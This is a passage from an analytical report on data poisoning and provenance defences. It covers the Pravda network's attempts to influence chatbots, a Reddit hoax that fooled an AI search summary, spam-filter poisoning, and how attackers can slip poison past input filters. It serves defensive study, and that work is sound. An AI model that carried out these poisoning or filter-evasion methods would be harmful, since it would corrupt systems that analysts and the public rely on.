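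404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* linked a map edit to betting on Polymarket. The edit showed a false Russian advance on the city of Myrnohrad and coincided with the settlement of a bet on whether Russia would take the city by mid-November. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* adds that users had put $1.3 million into the market and that the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November. An unnamed source told the magazine that ISW had fired the researcher, which ISW did not confirm.

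A false edit was certainly made, but the motive is inferred from its timing, which is itself in doubt. 404 Media dates the false capture to just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November (5:48 a.m. in Washington), many hours before the night ISW named. Suspicious bettors also pointed to an earlier ISW map that showed a railway in the city of Kupiansk in Russian hands shortly before another bet closed, when two rival maps did not. That could also have been manipulation, or an honest disagreement about a confused battle.

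In both cases, Polymarket took a result from one source and paid out, so the manipulation did not require a system that learns. Pilots and air traffic controllers also rely on the airport's readings, and people with more at stake than a bet use ISW's maps. Software that copied the false advance into its record of the war that night would have kept it after ISW corrected the map, unless somebody deleted it.

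### The Pravda network

The largest suspected attempt to influence AI systems is the Pravda network, a group of websites that translate and republish material from pro-Kremlin sources. The French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, an audit for the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024 and concluded that it was aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. As evidence of intent, they quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

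NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%, according to infoDOCKET (2025). Seven weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran their own test and got a very different result (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025).

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
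|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material | 15 false stories | 13 questions, each asked 32 times |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that cited a Pravda site | Not in the public summary | 8% |

Alyukov and colleagues criticised the NewsGuard audit for withholding its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own test was limited to 13 questions in English, each asking for a "yes" or "no" before the explanation, which is not how most people talk to a chatbot. Before that test, the companies had several weeks to react to NewsGuard's widely reported findings, though neither study shows whether they did. Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users meet Russian disinformation,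 because both teams started from stories they knew to be false.

All 34 citations of the Pravda network came in answers to the ten narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. The other three questions concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them cited the network. Only four of the 34 answers that cited it used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the rest warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation outlet, but about ten treated the Pravda site as one side among conflicting reports. An analyst who reads such an answer may think there is a real dispute.

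Alyukov and colleagues attributed the citations to data voids rather than to a successful campaign to "groom" language models. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions, and that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies almost everything. This is a reasonable argument about what the network's owners intended, but a weaker one about the danger, because the two explanations are compatible. The network published the pages, and the data voids led searches to return them. According to Lawfare, some chatbot errors are accidental side effects of widely copied falsehoods, and others come from deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems.

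Both audits examined answers from chatbots that can search the web, so neither can show that false material changed a model's weights. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, looked for evidence of that in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, which is still tiny compared with the roughly two billion items in each monthly release.

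DFRLab tested whether a model had absorbed such text by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model, the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. DFRLab couldn't test Pravda this way, because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. The model did reproduce, almost exactly, a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The archive had stored that article at least 17 times. But the method recovered nothing from another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites.

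A Chinese network called Glassbridge mostly failed because its pages load their text with JavaScript. Common Crawl's software doesn't run JavaScript, so the archive stored the pages without their text. Press releases on the same sites didn't need JavaScript, and the model could reproduce one of them almost word for word.

DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised", but its tests support only the narrower claim that some state propaganda got into one model's training data. A model that can recite an article when given its first line doesn't necessarily repeat the article's claims when asked about the subject. DFRLab also cites the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues, which didn't test whether a model would come to state a falsehood as fact.

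Some developers have acted without waiting for better evidence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the network's domains from its training data. The precaution is sensible, but it makes the network's effect harder to measure, because researchers can't observe how the articles would have affected a model that was never trained on them.

### Volunteers against AI

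In 2026 some people began openly trying to poison AI systems. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project that asks website owners to hide links in their pages. The links lead the software that collects training data to code full of logic errors. The organisers say they want to damage machine intelligence because they consider it a threat to humanity, and an unnamed member told *The Register* that the people involved work for major American AI companies. Landymore reports no effect on any model and notes that developers might easily filter out the material.

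The project's aim is hard to achieve because the buggy code is mixed with all the sound code in a training set. Halder and colleagues found that general damage of this kind depended on the poisoned share of the data, and a few thousand websites might not supply enough buggy code.

AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that members of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, after his vice-president bit him. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary gave this as fact to users who asked whether Trump was dead. The error had apparently gone by August. Because it was temporary and appeared in a summary of search results, it suggests retrieval poisoning, although AdNews doesn't say how the posts reached the model or how long the answer stayed up.

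This case is rare in that both the false output and the intention are on record. It also shows that a famous subject can have a data void exactly where an adversary needs one. Few people get more news coverage than the American president, but journalists seldom report that he is still alive. Similarly, newspapers don't print daily notices that the navy is not holding an exercise in the strait, so a report of an invented exercise may go uncontradicted.

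### A trend detector that failed on its own

Google Flu Trends went wrong with no known attacker. Starting in 2008, Google used counts of flu-related searches to estimate flu levels in the United States before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) released its official figures. According to *The Parable of Google Flu*, *Nature* reported in February 2013 that the system was predicting more than double the CDC's figure for the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. It had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

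*Mistaken Analysis* (Lazer, 2014) attributes the errors in Google's flu estimates partly to Google's assumption that the relationship between searches and flu was constant, even though its own search technology kept changing. The system suffered from concept drift, some of which Google itself caused. The early version had also learned from a small number of flu seasons and partly tracked winter instead of flu, so it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began out of season.

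Suppose an adversary had paid people to search for flu symptoms so that American hospitals would prepare for the wrong epidemic. The estimates would have been too high for months at a time, with similar errors from week to week, as they in fact were. Anyone comparing the two series would have seen that the system was wrong but not why. To determine whether manipulation was the cause, an investigator would need to check the search logs for unusual accounts or bursts of identical queries.

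Outsiders could at least see that there was an error, because the CDC published an independent count every week. There is no such count for the strait's risk score. Without a profitable bet, the readings at Charles de Gaulle might have been blamed on a faulty thermometer. Evidence that somebody benefited can distinguish manipulation from error, but the system's own data usually doesn't contain it, and a government hiding a flotilla is unlikely to leave evidence like a traceable bet.

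### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build these systems mostly measure worry and preparation. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations. Staff at 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Interviewees most often named poisoning as the attack that would affect them most, and the researchers thought Tay's fame might be part of the reason.

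Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) later examined how well academic assumptions fit real systems. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, they compared survey responses from 271 practitioners about how they used AI with the six attacks that researchers study most, including poisoning. Each attack was possible in some real settings, but research papers often assumed that attackers had information that outsiders seldom have in practice.

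*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), by most of the same researchers, combines published reports of actual incidents with new ones. It covers 32 security incidents of all kinds, a small number for an industry of this size, and many stemmed from a failure to follow ordinary security practice. All this work predates the wide use of models that search the web and keep memories, so it provides little evidence about the easiest ways to attack these systems today. Surveys also miss attacks that respondents never noticed.

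### How practical is poisoning?

Hershkovitz calls poisoning a practical method that is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", and advises governments to assume that some of it will happen. His main argument is that placing corrupted material where a system will collect it is cheap, while finding it, proving it and restoring a clean model are expensive. Screening tools have difficulty detecting false data designed to look valid, and audits of finished models can miss small distortions. He also points to a long history of similar behaviour on the web, such as organised political editing of Wikipedia and link farms that push pages up search rankings.

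His four cases are weaker than his argument. Adversaries outside the research world were responsible for only two of them, Tay and the Pravda network. In the third, Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia and the image collection LAION without altering either original. The fourth is a 2018 study on the blood thinner warfarin, in which small changes to patient data misdirected a medical model. The last two cases show that an attack is feasible, but not that anyone has carried one out.

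Sceptics start from what an attacker can realistically control. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) studied federated learning, in which many phones or other devices jointly train one model without sharing their raw data. They found that, against a realistic attacker, simple and lightweight defences made such systems highly robust to attempts to degrade the model as a whole. They didn't concentrate on attacks with a single chosen target, which are closer to what an adversary in the strait would want. Smith and Ingram's view that ordinary intrusion is often easier also supports the sceptics. Alyukov and colleagues add that exaggerating the danger is itself harmful, because Russian campaigns inflate their influence to justify their budgets and researchers who repeat the claims help them do it.

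Separating the routes of attack resolves much of this disagreement. Planting a page that a search tool will repeat is clearly practical, since a Reddit group did it with a story about a rabid vice-president. Corrupting a trusted source is also practical, at least for someone with a stolen password or a job at the source. The evidence is much weaker for attacks on what a system learns. Tay may be an example, and RT's article shows that propaganda can get into training data, but none of these cases shows an adversary slowly raising a baseline or planting a working backdoor in a system that people relied on. Hershkovitz may still be right about those attacks, but although he has shown that they would be cheap and hard to find, he has not yet shown that they are happening.

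### Why a short list proves little

The number of recorded cases depends on how many attacks happen and what share of them people notice and report. Five recorded cases could come from ten attacks if people notice and report half of them, or from 500 if they notice and report one in a hundred.

The known cases suggest that the chance of being caught varies widely. Tay posted in public, the White House could say within minutes that nothing had exploded, and traders watched the Paris temperature and the map of Myrnohrad because they had money on them. In each case the change was sudden, and people outside the system had both a reason to check it and some way of knowing the truth. A false trend that builds over months in a classified warning system would have no such outsiders to check it. Laboratory results are more worrying, since ordinary drift alarms almost never coincided with poisoned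 examples in the *Online AutoML* tests. Hershkovitz also warns of poison that lies dormant until a crisis, which could not appear in a list of past incidents until it took effect.

Organisations have reasons to keep quiet as well. Microsoft didn't explain how users had manipulated Tay, and ISW left the bets out of its statement. An intelligence agency that found a poisoned source would have even more reason to stay silent, because the adversary would learn from an announcement which trick had failed.

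There is some evidence that attacks are rare. Carlini and colleagues searched for real uses of the expired-domain attack and found none. A deliberate search is stronger evidence than a lack of reports, but this one covered only one method of attack.

An operator can also measure how well its staff catch false data. Suppose the team behind the strait system secretly adds 20 false ship tracks a month to a test copy, and the analysts find 18. If they find no other false tracks in a year, that is fairly good evidence that there were none, provided a real adversary's fakes are no better than the team's. If they find only one of the 20, a year without other finds is almost no evidence.

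## Checking where data came from

An operator who finds a false ship track will want to know who sent it, whether anyone altered it on the way, and what the system has already learned from it. The operator can find this out with a provenance check if the source signs its data and the system keeps good records. The check can also stop some false tracks before they reach the model.

### One radar reading, from station to model

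Suppose a coastal radar station in the strait counts 14 ships near the undersea cable at 06:00 on 3 March. Its computer writes a record containing the station's number, the time and the count.

The computer first calculates a hash of the record, which serves as its fingerprint. A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same record always gives the same hash, but changing the 14 to a 4 gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same hash. A hash sent with the record is not enough to reveal tampering, because an adversary who alters the record can calculate a new hash to match.

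The station therefore adds a digital signature, which it produces by combining the hash with a secret number called a private key. The warning system holds the matching public key, which can verify the station's signatures but can't create them. When the record arrives, the system recalculates the hash and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. The check fails if anyone has changed the record or signed it with a different key. The signature has to cover the time as well as the count. Otherwise an adversary could record the station's message on a quiet morning and send it again while the flotilla sails.

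The system then writes the record and its signature to a log that allows additions but no changes. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. If a technician later finds that the radar counted one ship twice, the technician adds and signs a new entry with the corrected count of 13, and the original entry of 14 stays in the log. Someone with full control of the log could still rewrite it and recalculate every later hash. To guard against this, the operator can regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, who would notice if earlier entries changed.

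The final check runs each night, just before the model trains or the baseline updates. The software verifies the signatures and the chain again, in case someone has tampered with the stored data since it arrived.

### The 2025 guidance

Most of these steps appear in NSA (2025), an information sheet on AI data security published in May of that year. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It names three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift.

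Under the guidance, the original data should carry a cryptographic signature, and whoever revises it should sign the revision. Operators should keep the data's history in a signed, append-only database and verify the database's certificate before each training run. If that check fails, they should abort training and audit the whole database. The agencies also want suppliers of data sets and models to certify that their products contain no data known to be compromised.

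The advice on drift is less sound. The guidance treats gradual change as more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change as more likely to be an attack. An adversary who reads this will choose a slow ramp, like the one that misled the Abilene traffic detector. The rule can also lead analysts to mistake drift for an attack. The guidance's own examples of drift include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change every reading at once.

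The sheet's recommendations are not legally binding. The Australian government's copy still carried its original date at the end of 2025. The agencies concede that they can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering false material out of web-scale data. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Following that advice strictly might mean running the strait system without most of its news.

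### A satellite signal that receivers can check

Satellite navigation shows how authentication can work on a live signal that anyone can receive. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has a free service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). It became operational on 24 July 2025 after more than three years of public testing, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*.

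A receiver works out its position from the time each signal takes to arrive and from the navigation message, which contains the satellites' orbits and the time. OSNMA lets the receiver check the message. Each satellite has room for only 600 bits of authentication data every 30 seconds, and one signature of a common type takes up 512 bits. Galileo therefore broadcasts short tags and reveals the key for each tag only afterwards.

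The satellite sends its navigation data in one 30-second block. In the next block, it sends a tag calculated from that data and a secret key, and in the one after that it usually sends the key itself. The receiver then calculates its own tag and compares the two. Once the key is public, anyone could use it to forge a tag, but the forgery would arrive too late. The receiver needs its own clock to detect that a tag is late.

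It also has to know that the key is genuine. Galileo's operators start with a random key and hash it repeatedly to make a long chain:

Kᵢ = Hash(Kᵢ₊₁).

The keys are released in reverse order, starting from the end of the chain. A receiver can hash a newly released key to get an earlier one, but nobody can use it to work out the next one. The last key in the chain, K₀, has an ordinary digital signature, so one signature authenticates all the keys. Some satellites don't transmit tags, and others send tags for them.

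*Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) names Septentrio and u-blox among the leading manufacturers whose receivers support the service. Receivers using it check that Galileo's time agrees with their own clocks, but some set those clocks from a source an outsider can tamper with. Without breaking the cryptography, the researchers changed the clocks and broadcast false signals with a matching time. Two commercial receivers and two based on software radio accepted the signals as authentic and reported positions the researchers had chosen.

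The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) explains that OSNMA authenticates the message but not the measurement of distance, and doesn't guarantee the position a receiver calculates. The document also rules out safety-critical uses unless a certified system supplements the service. ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) describes meaconing, an attack on distance measurements in which an adversary captures real satellite signals and rebroadcasts them nearby.

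A second Galileo service will protect the distance measurement with encrypted signals. Five satellites transmitted these signals for two hours on 16 September 2026, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated positions from them, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026). The Norwegian receivers were at an event where the authorities deliberately broadcast false signals. Validation of the service is due in 2027.

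An adversary can also make genuine data fail the check. Researchers from the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded satellite signals in eastern Estonia during real jamming, in which a strong radio signal drowns out weaker ones. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reports that the receiver kept tracking the satellites, but authentication failed for some of them even though nobody was sending false signals. If an operator discards everything that fails authentication, a jammer can therefore deprive the system of data. Making exceptions during jamming would preserve some of that data but could also let in forged signals.

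### Ships and aircraft

The strait system relies heavily on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity, position and speed. These broadcasts carry no signature. According to *Authenticating AIS and VDES*, an article from IALA, the international body for marine navigation aids, the main protection used to be that the radios were expensive and hard to obtain. Cheap software radios and free programs have since removed that barrier. In December 2022, IALA recommended that its members work towards providing a way to authenticate all their data.

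Aircraft broadcast their positions through a system called ADS-B, without encryption or authentication. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers used inexpensive equipment to insert nonexistent aircraft into ADS-B data.

*Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* (2026) describes a September 2024 trial in which British and Irish lighthouse authorities tested signed ship messages in the busy radio traffic around the port of Felixstowe. The researchers broadcast a virtual buoy, which exists only on ships' screens, marking safe water to its north. They sent the signature and a timestamp straight afterwards on a separate channel, so older equipment could still read the original message. They then broadcast an unsigned copy, changed only to place the safe water to the south.

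The ship's ordinary equipment couldn't read signatures and replaced the true buoy with the false one. The researchers' own receiver verified the first message, rejected the second and kept the correct buoy on its chart.

The trial shows that signing can work without disrupting older radios, though the simulated attacker had no valid key and didn't jam the signature channel. Adoption is harder, since no ship's standard equipment could check such signatures at the time, and a guideline on the technique was still awaiting IALA's approval in May 2025. A warning system that rejected unsigned broadcasts today would miss almost every ship. Trinity House's *securing maritime data communications* notes that an existing international scheme already uses signatures to authenticate electronic nautical charts.

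### Signed photographs

For images and video, the main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its Content Credentials are signed data, attached to a file, that can record the file's origin and edits. The 2025 guidance recommends them for tracking media but warns that they don't show whether the content is true.

A screenshot of a picture is a new file without the original credentials, so missing credentials prove little. Valid credentials can also mislead. At a 2018 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the image forensics researcher Hany Farid supported secure cameras but pointed out that someone can use one to photograph a manipulated picture. The new photograph would have valid credentials even though the picture it shows is fake.

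At the same workshop, Matthew Turek of the US defence research agency DARPA distinguished between an image's digital integrity, meaning that its pixels and attached data are consistent, and its semantic integrity, meaning that other evidence supports what it supposedly shows. An unaltered photograph of a 2019 naval exercise has digital integrity even if its caption says it was taken this morning. Cryptography can help check digital integrity, but checking semantic integrity requires evidence from outside the file.

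### Authentic and still false

Sensors have the same weakness as Farid's camera. If somebody did hold a hairdryer to the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport, a signature would have proved only that the false reading came from that thermometer.

The problem is widespread at sea. Transmitters on land or in the air can send false satellite signals strong enough to mislead the receivers of every ship nearby, and the ships then broadcast the wrong positions without any deceit by their crews. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched the broadcasts of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They found 31 zones where ships' reported movements were repeatedly impossible, and strong evidence of false satellite signals in at least 22 of them. The affected ships in each zone typically came from dozens of countries,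 which makes a conspiracy among their crews unlikely.

One zone of false ship positions was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 after its satellite navigation went wrong. The same false pattern had appeared there in January. If every ship had signed its broadcasts, all the signatures would have been valid even though the positions were false.

Raymaker and colleagues used the content of the position data to detect false positions. They flagged ships that appeared on land, moved faster than 60 knots or strayed more than 5 kilometres from their predicted course, and then looked for places where many ships did so at once. They missed smaller errors and episodes shorter than half an hour, so the problem is probably more extensive than they found. A careful adversary in the strait could shift ships' reported positions by 2 kilometres, which may be enough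 to hide a vessel loitering over a cable.

The method also excludes, by design, cases that affect only one ship, such as faulty equipment or a crew falsifying its own position. A smuggler's ship with its own valid key could sign false position reports, though the signature would at least make them harder to deny later.

Keys can also be stolen, as the Associated Press's account was, or misused by the people they were issued to, as access to the map of Ukraine may have been. If the editor of the map had needed a personal key, the false advance would still have passed the check, but the log would have shown whose key had approved it. When a thief signs a message with a stolen key, the log shows the victim's key instead. The owner can revoke the key once the theft is discovered, but then has to work out when it happened, because everything signed since then is suspect.

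### Sources that sign nothing

Most of the news, forum posts and web pages that the strait system reads carry no signature from their authors. The padlock in a web browser shows only that a page came from the named site and that nobody altered it on the way. Anyone who buys an expired domain can get a valid padlock for it.

Hashes help with collections that somebody has already compiled. The 2025 guidance recommends that compilers publish a hash for every item and that users discard any download that doesn't match. This blocks the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues described, but it also blocks honest changes. If an editor corrects the spelling of a ship's name, the article's hash changes, and a system that follows the rule strictly will reject the corrected version. Hashes also can't be used to check this morning's news, because there is no earlier hash to compare.

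The guidance suggests relying on agreement between sources for web crawls, because they have no trusted original to compare against. For instance, a developer might accept an image caption only if it appears on many websites. This makes manipulation harder for an adversary who controls one site, but sites that agree may not be independent. The Pravda network's sites republish the same material, and a hired marketing firm can post many versions of one claim.

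A signature that the operator adds on arrival can also create false confidence, because it protects the stored copy of an article from later tampering whether or not the article is true.

### What provenance makes possible

Signatures can limit the attacker's share of the data, even though they don't show that a record is true. Suppose 40 coastal stations each send the strait system one record an hour, and the attacker has taken over two of them. The lighthouse researchers warn that one transmitter can send thousands of false ship messages a minute, so the first row of the table is based on 2,000 false records a minute from outside.

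| What the system accepts | False records per hour | Attacker's share ν |
|---|---|---|
| Any record, signed or not | about 120,000 | 99.97% |
| Signed records, with no limit per station (each captured station sends one a second) | 7,200 | 99.5% |
| Signed records, at most one per station per hour | 2 | 5% |

Signatures alone hardly help, because a captured station can sign any number of records. They become useful when the system also limits how much each key can contribute and controls who gets a key. Without the second control, an adversary could register a thousand stations. With both controls, a detector that learns from individual records gets the ceiling on influence that Kloft and Laskov calculated for an attacker with a 5% share of the data. A system that learns from news websites lacks this protection, because anyone can start another site.

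Signatures also let operators trace the damage. Suppose the coastguard discovers in June that intruders have controlled station 7 since 3 March. It can search the log to find every record the station has signed since then and every training run that used one. The software can quickly recalculate a 30-day average without those records. Correcting a trained model takes more work, but the log shows the last copy saved before the intrusion.

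Removing a source's data works only if every copy and summary keeps a record of where its contents came from. If a language model condenses ten reports into a note and stores the note without listing them, a false claim from station 7 can remain in the note after the operator deletes everything the station sent. The operator also needs the old data to retrain the system. The 2025 guidance allows operators to delete material that is no longer relevant, but if the coastguard deleted last winter's genuine records in May, it would have little to retrain with in June.

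Records that fail a check are worth keeping outside the training data. Raymaker and colleagues found persistent false positions in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 Iran war nearly halted shipping there. One case doesn't show that false signals are a reliable sign of war, but analysts couldn't test the idea with data from a system that deleted every implausible position on arrival.

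## Filtering inputs and limiting updates

If intruders take over a coastal radar station, the false reports it sends will carry valid signatures. The operator can still discard reports whose contents look wrong, and can limit how much the accepted ones change the model.

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) examines how well common input filters protect a model that learns by online gradient descent. It assumes that the adversary knows the filter's exact rule and sends only examples the filter accepts. The filter's value then depends on how far the adversary can steer the model with those examples.

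### What three filters let through

Suppose the strait system learns to tell warships from fishing boats with a linear model, which multiplies each feature of a ship by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "warship". The engineers scale the features so that the average ship scores zero on each. Each example labelled "warship" pushes the weights in the direction of its features, and each "fishing boat" pushes them the opposite way. The push is weak if the model already gives the example the right label with confidence.

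The simplest filter is a size limit R, which discards any example too far from zero. It restricts how hard an example can push, but not in which direction. Wang and colleagues proved that an adversary can bring the weights within a distance ε of any target with about

K = C log(λ/ε)

false examples, where λ is the size of the target weights and C depends on R and the learning rate. The adversary adds the false examples at the end of the stream, so no honest data pulls the model back. The logarithm appears because each false example removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 2%, then 114 false examples remove 90% of the distance, and another 114 remove 90% of what is left. When R is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of false examples the adversary needs, but it also discards more honest data.

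The distance-to-centre filter starts from the average warship and the average fishing boat in a set of trusted examples. It discards any new example that lies farther than τ from the average for its label. The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two averages. It gives an example x with label y the score

|(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)|,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two classes and μ_y is the average for label y. It discards the example if the score exceeds τ.

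Suppose the average warship has a scaled speed of +3, the average fishing boat has −3, and the two averages are otherwise the same. The slab filter then checks only speed. If it accepts ships within 2 of the average for their label, every accepted "warship" is faster than the average ship and every accepted "fishing boat" is slower. An adversary therefore can't teach the model that slow ships are warships, however many examples they send. If the filter accepts ships within 4 of the average, it will accept some slow ships that the adversary has labelled "warship".

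| Filter | The attack works quickly if | No number of false examples is enough if |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | always | never |
| Distance to centre | the accepted region around either average includes zero | both regions are so small that everything in them pushes away from the adversary's target |
| Slab | either slab includes zero | neither slab includes zero, and the target lies the opposite way along the line from where honest data pushes |

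Between these conditions, the outcome depends on details such as the size of the examples the filter accepts. In one worked case, an adversary tries to move a model's single weight from 0.5 to 1, and needs only one false example if it can choose any example. If the filter accepts only examples of size 10, the adversary needs at least 8. At size 20 it needs at least 551, because the model already classifies such large examples confidently and barely learns from them. At size 2.5 the first example moves the weight past the target, to 1.058, and the adversary cannot bring it back.

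The slab filter's guarantee also doesn't cover an adversary who lets the model rely even more on speed while training it to treat ships with a certain call sign as harmless. Wang and colleagues left targeted attacks and backdoors to future work.

### How the filters performed

The filters were tested on tumour measurements with nine features, film reviews with 100, and two sets of small images with 784. In one group of tests, the adversary tried to turn the model into its exact opposite with 80 to 200 false examples. The slab filter could block the attack while accepting 70% to 80% of the honest examples.

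A filter that measures distance along a single line can accept many honest examples because it leaves out most of the ways in which they differ. If an honest image deviates from its class average by about 1 on each of 784 independent features, its total distance from the average is about 28, but its distance along any given line is only about 1. A filter that uses total distance may therefore discard most of the honest images if it is tight enough to stop the attack.

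In a more realistic group of tests, the adversary supplied 10% of the stream at random positions, knew only past data, and tried to cause errors on honest examples throughout. The slab filter did best on all four tasks. The size limit generally did worst, though the distance-to-centre filter did not beat it on the film reviews. Errors were usually lowest when the filter accepted 70% or 90% of the honest examples, because stricter filters slowed learning too much.

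The difficulty of the task also mattered. Honest data quickly repaired the damage on the tumour measurements, but on the film reviews, with a weak filter, the adversary caused more errors than they sent false examples. Wang and colleagues showed why with two artificial tasks, each protected only by a size limit. In the first, every honest example contains all the information the model needs, and an adversary who adds one false example for every ten honest ones can't cause errors on more than 10% of the honest examples. In the second, there are 10,000 features and each honest example is informative about only one, so the same adversary can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples. News articles are probably closer to the second task than radar tracks are, since each article uses only a few of the words that matter.

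### What the filter treats as normal

Both averages came from data the adversary could not tamper with, such as 5,000 film reviews set aside at the start. An operator in the strait would need to find such data and keep it current without letting a slow ramp shift the filter along with the model.

Even a clean filter has trouble catching poisoned data that looks ordinary. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes outlier filters as largely ineffective against correctly labelled poison and stealthy backdoors. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) presents an attack on models that predict a number, such as a risk score. The attack chooses false data points for both the damage they do and how hard they are to detect, and it got past existing defences. A new defence, BayesClean, which accounts for the model's uncertainty, did better.

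Some filters compare new data with the predictions of a reference model. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes one that discards a fixed share of new records, choosing those that differ most from the predictions. If the share is 10%, the system loses a tenth of its data even when none of it has been manipulated, and the discarded records are the ones most likely to show a real change.

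### Testing data before learning from it

An operator can also train a test copy of the system on new data and see whether the copy gets worse. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), using SpamBayes, a popular program that learned which words were typical of spam.

In a study of the spam filter SpamBayes, the adversary sent spam stuffed with ordinary words. SpamBayes trained on these messages, correctly labeled as spam, and learned to count the ordinary words as evidence of spam. When the attack used 90,000 common words from internet discussion groups and made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misfiled 36% of legitimate mail. Because the attack messages were very long, they contained far more than 1% of the words in the training data.

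In a focused attack, the adversary wanted to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and filled spam with words that the message was likely to contain. An adversary who sent 300 of these spam messages and guessed 30% of the words changed how the program classified 60% of the target messages.

The defence measured the harm done by each new message. It drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing mail, trained the program with and without the new message, and counted the extra mistakes, averaging the results over five runs. Every attack message stuffed with dictionary words reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. A threshold between these figures caught every dictionary attack and rejected no ordinary spam, though the trial involved only 120 ordinary messages.

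The same test failed against focused attacks, because the only message they harmed had not yet arrived and so wasn't in the test set. Likewise, the strait system's test set can't include a flotilla that has never sailed. Tests on trusted data therefore stop attacks that make a model worse in general, but can miss an attack aimed at a single future event.

Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the program's thresholds after each round of training. This stopped the program from marking legitimate mail as spam. But even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail, the program labelled almost all the real spam "unsure", which would have left users to sort it themselves.

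### Limiting each source

Large mail services have faced such poisoning attacks in practice. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to shift Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, though Bursztein doesn't say how far any of them shifted the filter.

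Bursztein recommends capping the number of training examples each user or internet address can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. If a user's first report counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, a thousand reports from one account count as only about 7.5. These limits stop a single source from dominating the data by sending many reports, but, as with the radar stations' keys, they don't stop an adversary with many identities. Bursztein notes that such limits have helped create a black market in accounts and addresses. Caps also waste honest data, since the best radar in the strait gets no more influence than the worst.

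### Waiting, and keeping an old copy

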